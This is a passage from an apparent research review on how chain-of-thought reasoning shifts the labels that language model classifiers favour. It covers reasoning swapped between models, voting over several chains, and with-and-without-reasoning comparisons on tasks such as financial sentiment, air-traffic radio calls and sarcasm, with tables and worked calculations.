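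In a second test, one model answered questions using reasoning that another model had written. Wan and colleagues selected questions where the reasoning was sufficient to support one answer but the answering model had initially preferred another. The table shows how often the answering model switched to the answer that the reasoning supported. SocialIQA consists of questions about social situations.

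| Questions | Reasoning from | Answer from | Strong belief | Medium | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | Mistral-7B | OLMo-2-7B | 50.0% | 63.6% | 77.6% |
| CommonsenseQA | OLMo-2-7B | Mistral-7B | 51.0% | 71.8% | 83.3% |
| SocialIQA | Mistral-7B | OLMo-2-7B | 41.7% | 42.5% | 56.5% |
| SocialIQA | OLMo-2-7B | Mistral-7B | 38.0% | 56.7% | 69.8% |

The answering model's preference could not have shaped the reasoning here, so the failures to switch happened at the second step. But the researchers did not change how strong the beliefs were, so the trend from strong to weak beliefs is still a correlation.

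The probabilities a model assigns to labels when it answers without reasoning also reflect its knowledge of the question and any bias toward particular answer words. If label bias behaves like the beliefs in this study, collapse should persist after reasoning when the favored label has a large lead in probability and shrink when the lead is small.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) provides causal evidence that a model's explanations can follow an irrelevant preference. The researchers asked language model judges to compare two summaries, one from a language model and one from older software. They kept the texts the same but hid the source labels, showed them correctly, swapped them or replaced them with uninformative badges. Changing the labels affected both the verdicts and the explanations.

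Asking the judge to reason through fixed criteria did not prevent this, because the judge could still fit its reasoning to the labels. Verdicts and explanations became much more stable when the judge had to finish its notes on the evidence before scoring anything and could not edit them afterwards. The preference in this experiment came from a cue in the prompt, so the result may not apply to a preference for an output label.

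### Swapping reasoning between models

In *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran a larger exchange with seven reasoning models. They gave each model's reasoning to all seven models, making 49 combinations, and always read the answer from first-token probabilities. Their data included items from MNLI, the similar three-way dataset SNLI, and αNLI, which asks for the better of two explanations. One hundred people had labelled each item.

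The reasoning almost completely determined accuracy. Without reasoning, the seven models' accuracy on MNLI ranged from 43.7% to 73.4%. All seven scored 60.9% with reasoning from Olmo 3 and 67.2% with reasoning from GPT-OSS 20B. Such close agreement would be unlikely if the models had often chosen different labels, although accuracy alone does not show which labels they chose.

Chen and colleagues used analysis of variance, which divides the variation in a result among its possible sources. They applied it to the model's accuracy and to the distance between its label probabilities and the distribution of human answers.

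| Dataset | Measure | Due to the reasoning | Due to the answering model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | accuracy | 99.5% | 0.1% |
| MNLI | distance from human answers | 8.7% | 83.3% |
| SNLI | accuracy | 98.6% | 0.2% |
| SNLI | distance from human answers | 22.2% | 67.7% |
| αNLI | accuracy | 99.4% | 0.1% |
| αNLI | distance from human answers | 15.2% | 76.9% |

The reasoning therefore determined which label was most probable, while the answering model largely determined how much probability the other labels kept. The percentages describe differences among 49 average scores, not among individual items, and on MNLI the average accuracies after reasoning differed by no more than 8.5 points.

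Because the researchers changed the reasoning and kept the items fixed, this is causal evidence about the second step. It suggests that if a reasoning model still favors one label, the preference mostly arose while it was writing its reasoning. Collapse should then shrink if the reasoning reaches varied and well-founded conclusions. If the reasoning usually reaches the same conclusion, the model will favor that conclusion's label, whatever it preferred before.

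Chen and colleagues also cut the reasoning off at ten points. On MNLI, the first half of the reasoning explained only 4.3% of the variation in accuracy, the first nine tenths explained 65.2%, and the full text explained 99.5%. They suggest that the explicit conclusion at the end has a strong effect. If so, the second step may do little more than copy it, but they did not test this by removing the conclusion. On αNLI, the first half already explained 41.7% of the variation, so the earlier text can matter too.

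The models in this exchange followed borrowed reasoning much more closely than those in Wan and colleagues' test, possibly because they were trained to reason at length before answering. Wan and colleagues also tested only questions where the answering model had initially disagreed with the reasoning, which makes resistance easier to see.

### More certain verdicts after reasoning

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, asked language models to judge responses with and without first writing a brief explanation. They measured how widely each model spread its probability across the possible verdicts. The table gives the average standard deviation on RewardBench, a set of response pairs with human preferences, with verdicts rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

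| Judge | Task | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | score one response | 0.039 | 0.103 |
| GPT-4o | choose between two | 0.002 | 0.065 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | score one response | 0.060 | 0.101 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | choose between two | 0.215 | 0.318 |

The spread was smaller with reasoning in all 12 comparisons that Wang and colleagues report. The models and items were the same, so the request for an explanation caused the difference. They suggest that the initial uncertainty disappears as the model commits to one line of reasoning.

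Measuring the spread after a single explanation leaves out part of the uncertainty, however. The total variance of a verdict has two parts:

Var(y | x) = average over z of Var(y | x, z) + variance over z of the mean verdict given z

The judges always wrote the most probable next token, so each item had only one explanation. The researchers therefore measured the spread of possible scores after that explanation, but not how much scores would vary between explanations. Suppose half of a model's possible explanations always lead to a score of 3 and the other half always lead to a score of 7. The standard deviation is 0 after any one explanation, but 2 across repeated runs that each sample a new explanation.

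Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, avoids this problem by collecting eight separate answers to each question. The study used the 8B and 32B versions of Qwen3, which can answer with reasoning switched on or off, so the two conditions shared the same model weights. If n of the answers to a question are wrong, and nₐ of them give wrong answer a, the probability that two randomly chosen wrong answers match is:

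C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

Reasoning raised average C in all ten comparisons across model sizes and datasets. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions with four options, it rose from 0.65 to 0.77 for the 8B model and from 0.61 to 0.74 for the 32B model. If wrong answers were spread evenly over the three incorrect options, they would match about a third of the time. The increase remained in all nine comparisons that could be restricted to questions with at least two errors both with and without reasoning.

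This is causal evidence of more concentration within a question, but not of collapse across questions. If every wrong answer to one question is A and every wrong answer to the next is C, the measure is at its maximum even though the model uses both letters. Reasoning also reduced errors. The share of questions with fewer than half the answers correct fell from an average of 36.9% to 13.6%.

Althoubi argues that position bias, a preference for options in certain positions, cannot explain the increase because the weights and the prompt stayed the same. But reasoning might change how strongly this bias affects the answer. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that position bias grew with chain-of-thought prompting in three models and reversed direction in a fourth. Tests with several option orders would be needed to tell whether position bias explains the increase.

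Greater certainty also makes offsets less useful. If a model assigns 98% to "unknown" and 1% to "true" after reasoning, "unknown" leads by ln 98, or about 4.6, in log probability. An offset large enough to reverse that lead would also change many correct "unknown" answers with similar scores. When Althoubi combined the probability of Qwen3-8B's final answer with five other signals, a higher probability predicted a correct answer with reasoning off but an error with reasoning on. The final score may therefore reflect how strongly the reasoning favored an answer rather than how good the evidence was.

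### Repeated checks and the label "fake"

In *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?*, Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026) studied models that classify claims as real or fake. Reasoning models identified a higher share of the fake claims than instruction-tuned models and wrote more verification steps. The researchers suggest that a model tends to answer "fake" if any check finds a problem, so more checks make that answer more likely.

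A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose each check raises a false alarm on a real claim with probability 0.05 and finds a problem in a fake claim with probability 0.20. If the checks are independent and one problem is enough for the label "fake", the probability of that label after k checks is 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ, where f is the probability for a single check. On a test set with equal numbers of real and fake claims, the results are:

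| Checks | Fake claims called "fake" | Real claims called "fake" | Overall share of "fake" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48.8% | 14.3% | 31.5% |
| 12 | 93.1% | 46.0% | 69.5% |
| 50 | 100.0% | 92.3% | 96.2% |

Going from 3 checks to 12 changes the model's favored label from "real" to "fake", although it still distinguishes real claims from fake ones. With 50 checks, it nearly collapses to answering "fake" for every claim. This bias comes from the rule for combining the checks, since no single check strongly favors "fake".

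The published accuracies fit this account. On three of the four test sets, GPT-OSS 120B scored below a classifier that always answers "real". On PolitiFact++, for example, it scored 57.1%, while always answering "real" would score 66.7%. Overuse of "fake" would produce such a result, but frequent errors on both labels could also produce it.

The evidence for this pathway is correlational, because the reasoning models differ from the others in their training as well as in the number of checks. The researchers removed individual reasoning steps and measured how the probability of the predicted label changed. About 43% of the steps in correct explanations lowered that probability. But they did not report whether removing checks made the same model answer "fake" less often, which would test the pathway directly.

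### Abstaining in the reasoning

Reasoning can also lead a model towards a fallback label. In *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026) gave five models questions that invited a gender stereotype but did not contain enough information to answer them. The options were a stereotyped answer, an anti-stereotyped answer and a version of "unknown", which was always correct. The researchers used token scores to read the answer both with and without reasoning, so the readout method stayed the same.

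Three of the researchers annotated 257 reasoning chains for seven kinds of behavior. They trained classifiers on these annotations and used the classifiers to annotate another 27,308 chains. Abstention, in which the model notes that it lacks information and so chooses "unknown", was the only behavior associated with "unknown" answers. Logically coherent reasoning was about equally common whichever answer followed.

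The association with abstention exists partly because abstention is defined to include choosing "unknown". It is also correlational, since the researchers did not test whether adding or removing statements of abstention changed the label. Doing so while keeping the rest of the chain of thought fixed would show how much these statements affect the label.

Through this pathway, "unknown" answers should become more common when reasoning encourages abstention and less common when it leads the model to look for a definite answer. Both changes occurred. The share of "unknown" answers rose from 64.5% to 94.8% for Mistral-7B on BBQ, a common test of social bias, and fell from 85.1% to 68.1% for the reasoning model QwQ on SocioEconomicQA. Because "unknown" was always correct, a model that had collapsed onto it would have had perfect accuracy, so these questions cannot distinguish justified abstention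 from collapse.

Pearman and colleagues suspect that the model answers partly from habit, at least on familiar questions. Some chains of thought for ambiguous BBQ questions contained text from the less ambiguous versions of the same questions, which was not in the prompt. This suggests that the model had seen the dataset in training. Some biased answers also conflicted with the reasoning before them, so even after sound reasoning, a preference can still affect the result when the model chooses its answer.

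### Voting over several chains

Self-consistency, a common way to use chain-of-thought prompting, samples several chains and returns the most frequent answer. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes it as marginalising over reasoning paths. In the two-step formula, the vote estimates p(y | x) for each label and returns the label with the highest estimate. Voting reduces the effect of random variation between chains, but it does not remove a preference that they share.

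Suppose each chain for an item picks label A with probability 0.6 and label B with probability 0.4. If 11 chains are independent, the probability that a majority picks A is:

Σ C(11, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹¹⁻ᵏ = 0.753, summed over k = 6 to 11

Here C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose which k chains pick A. If every item in a test set has these probabilities, voting over 11 chains raises A's share of the labels from 60% to about 75%, and voting over 101 chains raises it to about 98%. The vote causes the increase, since each chain still picks A with probability 60%.

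Voting does not always increase a label's 60% share across a whole test set, because the effect depends on how the chains divide on each item. If every chain picks A on the same 60% of the items and B on the other 40%, voting changes nothing.

Accuracy can hide the effect. Suppose half the items have the gold label A and half have B. Each chain ends in A with probability 0.8 on the A items and 0.6 on the B items, so the answer depends on the input, but A is more likely than B on both kinds of item.

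| Chains in the vote | Share of answers that are A | Recall for A | Recall for B | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 80.0% | 40.0% | 60.0% |
| 5 | 81.2% | 94.2% | 31.7% | 63.0% |
| 11 | 87.1% | 98.8% | 24.7% | 61.7% |
| 101 | 99% | 100% | 2% | 51% |

With 11 chains, accuracy is slightly higher than with one, but recall for B falls from 40.0% to 24.7%. With 101 chains, the classifier picks A almost every time. If each chain had picked B on the B items with probability 0.6, the same vote would have improved recall for both labels.

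The calculation assumes that the chains for an item are independent. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, measured near-zero dependence between repeated answers to the same problem. The chains can still share an error, because they all come from the same probabilities. If the chains were copies of one another, extra votes would have no effect and A's share would stay at 60%.

Voting over several reasoning chains can select a wrong answer. In *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026), the winning answer among nine chains was wrong on 28.4% of reasoning problems with GPT-4.1 mini and 27.2% with Qwen2.5-7B. For each model, on 6.6% of all problems, at least one chain reached the correct answer but was outvoted. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that voting reduced expected accuracy on most of the hard science problems it tested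 with small models.

These studies concern individual problems rather than a preference for one label across a dataset, so they support the mechanism but do not show how often voting causes collapse. Comparing label shares from single chains with those from the vote on the same items would separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of voting.

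## Comparisons of the same models with and without reasoning

Running the same models on the same items with and without reasoning can show whether their label preferences change, if the results include how often the models used each label. Many comparisons report only accuracy or macro-F1, but readers can sometimes work out the label counts from these scores.

### Financial sentiment

In *Reasoning or Overthinking*, Vamvourellis and Mehta (2025) had three OpenAI models classify 4,845 sentences from financial news as positive, negative or neutral, and published paired confusion matrices for the task. Five to eight annotators with knowledge of finance had labelled each sentence by its likely effect on the company's share price. The direct prompt called for a label alone, and the short CoT prompt called for brief reasoning first. Both required a JSON reply, so the labels were read from the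 output in almost the same way.

The table shows each label's share of the predictions. The last three columns are calculated from the published matrices.

| Model and prompt | Positive | Negative | Neutral | Distance from gold shares | Kappa | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold labels | 28.2% | 12.5% | 59.3% | | | |
| GPT-4o, direct | 34.6% | 16.5% | 48.8% | 10.5 points | 0.62 | 0.777 |
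| GPT-4o, short CoT | 35.8% | 16.9% | 47.3% | 12.0 points | 0.57 | 0.738 |
| GPT-4.1, direct | 38.7% | 15.6% | 45.7% | 13.6 points | 0.61 | 0.771 |
| GPT-4.1, short CoT | 47.4% | 19.7% | 33.0% | 26.3 points | 0.49 | 0.678 |
| o3-mini, direct | 52.5% | 17.0% | 30.6% | 28.7 points | 0.50 | 0.700 |
| o3-mini, short CoT | 53.2% | 18.0% | 28.8% | 30.5 points | 0.48 | 0.682 |

GPT-4.1 changed the most. Its most common label switched from "neutral", at 45.7% of its answers, to "positive", at 47.4%, and the distance between its label shares and the gold shares almost doubled. The model was still far from collapse. With reasoning, it recognised 90% of the positive sentences and 90% of the negative ones, but its recall for neutral sentences fell from 69% to 51%.

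Chance cannot explain this shift. At least 615 sentences must have changed label for the neutral share to fall by 12.7 points. McNemar's statistic for "neutral" would be about 99 even if no sentence had been labeled neutral under both prompts, the case that gives the lowest value.

GPT-4o's label shares changed by less than two points between the direct and CoT prompts. Because o3-mini is a reasoning model, it reasons under both prompts, and its results do not test the effect of reasoning. On one sentence it used 721 tokens under the direct prompt, compared with 10 for GPT-4o. It favoured "positive" under both prompts. GPT-4.1's label shares with CoT were much closer to o3-mini's than to its own shares under the direct prompt.

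Some of the lost accuracy may reflect sensible reasoning that differs from the annotators' quick judgment. One sentence reported that an airline's traffic had risen by 3.2% and its capacity by 12.2%. All the annotators labelled it positive, and so did GPT-4o under the direct prompt. With short CoT, GPT-4o answered "negative" after reasoning that capacity had grown faster than demand. But disputed gold labels are not the main cause of the decline. GPT-4.1's macro-F1 fell by 0.114 on sentences where the annotators were unanimous, but by only 0.048 where 50% to 65% of them agreed.

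### When the label comes before the explanation

Vamvourellis and Mehta also tried a label-first prompt, in which the model gives its label and then explains it. Because the model generates tokens in order, the explanation cannot influence the label. The table shows macro-F1 on the unanimous sentences.

| Model | Label only | Label, then explanation | Short CoT | Long CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.895 | 0.865 | 0.841 | 0.866 |
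| GPT-4.1 | 0.890 | 0.830 | 0.776 | 0.799 |
| o3-mini | 0.797 | 0.825 | 0.776 | 0.784 |

The researchers conclude that giving the label first works better than reasoning first. But the label-first prompt also did worse than the label-only prompt for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. For GPT-4.1 the drop was 0.060, compared with 0.114 for short CoT, even though the model wrote no reasoning before the label. About half of the apparent harm from reasoning could therefore come from other differences between the prompts.

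One such difference is how the prompts define the answers. The models answered "YES", "NO" or "UNKNOWN", which the researchers converted to positive, negative and neutral. The direct prompt defines "YES" as good for the share price in the short term, while the other prompts define it as "good news". A routine report of a new office might count as good news but be unlikely to move the price. All the prompts reserve "UNKNOWN" for uncertainty rather than for a neutral effect.

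The label shares under the label-first prompt are unclear because the published figures conflict. According to the text, GPT-4.1 labelled neutral sentences "positive" in about 19% to 22% of all cases under CoT or label-first prompts, but the label-first confusion matrix gives 15.7%. Macro-F1 calculated from that matrix is also slightly higher than for direct prompting, whereas the separately reported scores are lower at every level of annotator agreement. The matrix for GPT-4.1 with long CoT is identical to the one for direct prompting, so it is probably a mistake.

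### From "entailment" to "neutral"

An older study, *Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty, 2023), found a shift towards the fallback label when it tested an early ChatGPT model, gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, on simple inference pairs. In one set of 100 pairs, the hypothesis replaced part of the premise with a word such as "someone", so the correct answer was always entailment. In another set of 900, the hypothesis left out a word such as "allegedly" from the premise, so the correct answer was always neutral.

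Under direct prompting, the model answered "entailment" for 53.0% of the first set and 79.9% of the second, so it chose the label more often where the label was wrong. The researchers then placed the premises inside longer sentences. Phrases like "She realized that" should preserve an entailment and phrases like "I suspect" should cancel it, but both kinds made the model answer "entailment" more often.

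With CoT, both additions instead made "entailment" less common and "neutral" more common, again regardless of the correct answer. Accuracy rose on the sets where "neutral" was correct and fell on almost all the sets where "entailment" was correct. CoT would have looked like a clear improvement on a test with only neutral pairs.

Basmov and colleagues also read a sample of the model's reasoning. The model reached the correct label through a correct explanation in 23.6% of cases and through a wrong explanation in another 23.6%. About half of the correct labels in the sample therefore came from faulty reasoning, which is what a general shift towards answering "neutral" would produce.

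### Warnings at a small airport

Darrell, Ghazanfari and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automated Air Traffic Safety Assessment Around Non-Towered Airports*, asked six models to classify radio calls between pilots at an airport without a control tower. The models chose between "nominal" for normal traffic, "warning" for a problem the pilots could still resolve, and "hazard" for an imminent collision or serious incident. The test set had 94 invented scenarios, with the correct labels split 31, 32 and 31. Each prompt contained zero, one or two examples per label.

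Under direct prompting, the model returned its label in JSON in one turn. With CoT, it reasoned in the first turn and returned the JSON in the second. GPT-4o with six examples and CoT had the best macro-F1, 0.828, compared with 0.789 for the same examples without CoT. It gave 78 correct answers with CoT and 75 without. GPT-4o had written the radio transcripts, which may have helped it.

Darrell and colleagues report F1 for each label and overall accuracy. Together these determine how often each model used each label, because F1 depends on the predicted count as well as the gold count. For Mistral-7B with CoT and no examples, the F1 scores were 0.488, 0.561 and 0.121, and the model got 44 scenarios right. Only one set of whole numbers fits all four figures, and it gives the full confusion matrix:

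| Gold label | Predicted "nominal" | Predicted "warning" | Predicted "hazard" |
|---|---|---|---|
| nominal | 10 | 21 | 0 |
| warning | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| hazard | 0 | 29 | 2 |

Under direct prompting, Mistral answered "warning" 28 times. With reasoning, it did so 82 times out of 94 (87%). Its 12 other answers were all correct, so it was still using the text, but its kappa was only 0.20.

The same calculation for the other models shows how CoT changed the number of "warning" answers, which should be 32:

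| Model | "Warning", no examples | Macro-F1, no examples | "Warning", six examples | Macro-F1, six examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 28 → 82 | 0.560 → 0.390 | 13 → 62 | 0.640 → 0.520 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34 → 77 | 0.687 → 0.416 | 20 → 47 | 0.515 → 0.743 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 31 → 75 | 0.663 → 0.456 | 13 → 30 | 0.726 → 0.687 |
| GPT-4o | 25 → 40 | 0.791 → 0.764 | 23 → 28 | 0.789 → 0.828 |
| GPT-5.4 | 37 → 34 | 0.782 → 0.747 | 31 → 24 | 0.818 → 0.759 |
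| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38 → 27 | 0.792 → 0.770 | 13 → 28 | 0.675 → 0.827 |

Without examples, CoT moved all three small models from fairly balanced answers to a strong preference for the middle label. With six examples, CoT corrected Claude's underuse of "warning" and improved its macro-F1 by 0.152. Qwen2.5-7B had the largest gain because many more of its answers were right, even though it went from underusing "warning" to overusing it.

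In Darrell and colleagues' table, adding examples lowered Mistral's F1 for "hazard" from 0.121 to 0.000 under CoT and raised it from 0.453 to 0.704 under direct prompting. Their text instead gives the drop under CoT as 0.453 to 0.000, but in the table 0.453 is the score for direct prompting without examples.

With six examples and CoT, Mistral never answered "hazard", so its F1 for that label was zero. Its other scores show that it called 30 of the 31 hazards "warning" and one "nominal", while it correctly labelled 29 of the nominal scenarios and 30 of the warnings. It merged hazards with warnings but still separated both from nominal scenarios, so it did not collapse onto one label.

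### A collapse that appeared with reasoning

In a two-label version of the task, Darrell and colleagues combined "warning" and "hazard" into "danger". The correct label was "nominal" for 31 scenarios and "danger" for 63. Mistral did collapse on this version, but only when the prompt combined CoT with examples. AUROC in the table is the probability that a randomly chosen danger scenario gets a higher danger score than a randomly chosen nominal one. A value of 0.5 means the scores do not help separate the two kinds of scenario.

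| Examples per label | "Nominal" answers, direct → CoT | Macro-F1, direct → CoT | AUROC, direct → CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 → 40 | 0.856 → 0.898 | 0.897 → 0.942 |
| One | 47 → 89 | 0.825 → 0.332 | 0.968 → 0.548 |
| Two | 42 → 91 | 0.877 → 0.300 | 0.984 → 0.425 |

With two examples per label, the classifier was right 88% of the time without chain-of-thought prompting. With it, the classifier answered "nominal" for 97% of the scenarios and had a kappa of 0.03. Adding an offset to the scores would probably not have helped, because the final scores no longer ranked dangerous scenarios above normal ones.

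Darrell and colleagues found that in Mistral's three-label records, the first turn often identified the right hazard, but the second turn, which extracted the label as JSON, returned a standard "nominal" or "warning" reply regardless. They therefore attribute the problem to the extraction turn rather than the reasoning. They do not say how often this happened, and direct prompting had no second turn, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of reasoning from that of extraction. A simple test would be to have another model read the label from the saved reasoning.

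The preferred label also depended on the label set. With examples and CoT, Mistral favoured "warning" but switched to "nominal" when "warning" was removed, even though every warning scenario then counted as "danger". By contrast, CoT without examples reduced GPT-4o's "danger" answers from 78 to 57 and raised its macro-F1 from 0.787 to 0.931.

### Sarcasm and a shared preference

Guo and colleagues publish results for nine models (their abstract says ten) on five datasets with two, four or six labels. Chain-of-thought prompting raised macro-F1 in 26 of the 45 combinations of model and dataset and lowered it in the other 19. They used the same answer format and extraction with and without chain-of-thought but did not report label shares.

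For two labels, accuracy and macro-F1 are enough to calculate how much the shares changed. Let e be the error rate, M the macro-F1, and s the sum of a label's gold share and its predicted share. If every reply contains one of the two labels, that label's F1 is 1 − e/s. The two values of s add up to 2, which gives:

s = 1 ± √[1 − e / (1 − M)]

The gold share is the same under both prompts, so s changes only if the model uses the label more or less often. The table shows s for the rarer label, presumably "sarcastic", in iSarcasmEval, a set of 1,400 tweets labelled sarcastic or not. The results are approximate because the scores are averages over five runs.

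| Model | s, direct | s, CoT | Change in the rarer label's share | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.00 | 0.77 | −23 points | 0.286 → 0.473 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.96 or 1.04 | 0.66 | −31 or −38 points | 0.320 → 0.530 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.72 | 0.71 | about 0 | 0.517 → 0.520 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.36 | 0.71 | +35 points | 0.621 → 0.522 |

Llama's scores under direct prompting imply that the rarer label applies to at most 29% of the tweets. Gemma must therefore have given that label to at least 71% of the tweets under direct prompting, and CoT greatly reduced this overuse. But Llama had used the label sparingly under direct prompting, and CoT made it overuse the label, which lowered its macro-F1.

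Under direct prompting, use of the rarer label varied by more than 60 points across the models. With CoT, it varied by about 11 points, and all four models overused the label. The label shares suggest that reasoning moved Gemma, Qwen and Llama towards the same moderate preference, although Gemma's and Qwen's scores improved and Llama's declined.

### Dialect features

Gains were larger on a task where the model had to check a text for a specific grammatical pattern. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched on and off. For each of 100 conversation extracts, the model decided whether each of five features of African American English was present. One feature was multiple negation, as in "can't nobody tell you it wasn't meant for you". The model answered in JSON in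 both conditions, and the researchers took the majority of five answers.

Reasoning raised the average F1 from 0.62 to 0.84 with a standard prompt (a gain of 0.219, confidence interval 0.147 to 0.307) and from 0.69 to 0.91 with prompts the model had written for itself. These figures average the F1 for "present" over the five features and leave out the F1 for "absent", so they differ from the macro-F1 over labels reported in the other studies.

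The improvement came from fewer false "present" answers. Average precision rose from 0.49 to 0.74, while recall rose only from 0.95 to 0.99. De Timmerman and colleagues do not report label shares, but their scores for multiple negation allow an estimate. The feature occurred in 11 or 12 extracts, and the model found all of them in both conditions. Without reasoning, its precision was 0.33, so it must have answered "present" for about 33 to 36 extracts. With reasoning, its F1 was 0.88, which implies 14 or 15 such answers.

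The model wrote its own prompts after being told that its earlier judgments had produced too many false positives. Without reasoning, these prompts improved F1 by 0.066, less than a third of the gain from reasoning. The researchers kept the model, prompt and readout the same when they switched reasoning on, so the gain is strong evidence that reasoning itself reduced the bias. However, the gold labels came from a single annotator, and the effect varied by feature. For singular "is" or "was" with a plural subject, reasoning made almost no difference, with one condition scoring 0.82 and the other 0.81.

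### Clinical text

*Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison, but it provides the least information about label bias. It tested 95 models on 87 tasks using medical records, case reports and online consultations in nine languages. With CoT, 82 models had lower overall scores. GPT-4o fell from 44.2 to 40.7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 44.8 to 43.3. The largest gain among the other 13 models was 2.2 points.

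These scores average accuracy on classification tasks, F1 on information extraction and a measure of word overlap on summaries and written answers. A lower score could therefore come from poorer summaries even if classification did not change. The researchers do not report label shares.

Invalid replies could also have contributed. For one analysis, Wu and colleagues kept only models that gave valid replies more than 90% of the time under CoT, which suggests that some models fell short of that rate. The models tested also include reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, which still reason when given the direct prompt. The study is good evidence that CoT often lowers performance on clinical text, but not that it makes models favour one label.

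### Changes in label shares and macro-F1

None of these comparisons tested a three-way classifier that had collapsed under direct prompting, so they don't show whether CoT can reduce a near-total collapse on such a task. The closest case is Gemma 3 4B on sarcasm, a task with two labels. An obvious test would use Qwen3.5-9B, which collapsed onto "unknown" in Yan and colleagues' logic tests, and read out its answers the same way before and after reasoning.

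The table gives results without reasoning first and with reasoning second. Shares marked with an asterisk are calculated from published scores.

| Task | Model | Readout | Change in label shares | Change in macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial sentiment, three labels (Vamvourellis and Mehta) | GPT-4.1 | JSON in both | neutral 45.7% → 33.0%, positive 38.7% → 47.4% | 0.771 → 0.678 |
| Same | GPT-4o | JSON in both | neutral 48.8% → 47.3%, positive 34.6% → 35.8% | 0.777 → 0.738 |
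| Same | o3-mini (reasons in both) | JSON in both | neutral 30.6% → 28.8%, positive 52.5% → 53.2% | 0.700 → 0.682 |
| Inference, three labels (Basmov and colleagues) | gpt-3.5-turbo | generated answers | towards "neutral" on embedded premises, size not reported | not reported |
| Air traffic, three labels, no examples (Darrell and colleagues) | Mistral-7B | JSON, in a second turn with CoT | warning 30% → 87%* | 0.560 → 0.390 |
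| Same, six examples | Mistral-7B | same | warning 14% → 66%, hazard 43% → 0%* | 0.640 → 0.520 |
| Same, six examples | GPT-4o | same | warning 24% → 30%* | 0.789 → 0.828 |
| Same, six examples | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | same | warning 14% → 30%* | 0.675 → 0.827 |
| Air traffic, two labels, two examples per label | Mistral-7B | same | nominal 45% → 97%* | 0.877 → 0.300 |
| Sarcasm, two labels (Guo and colleagues) | Gemma 3 4B | parsed text in both | rarer label −23 points* | 0.286 → 0.473 |
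| Same | Llama 3.1 8B | parsed text in both | rarer label +35 points* | 0.621 → 0.522 |
| Dialect features, present or absent (De Timmerman and colleagues) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | JSON in both, majority of five | multiple negation "present" about 33–36% → 14–15%* | not reported; average F1 for "present" 0.62 → 0.84 |
| 87 clinical tasks (Wu and colleagues) | 95 models | extraction scripts for each task | not reported | not reported; mixed score fell for 82 models |
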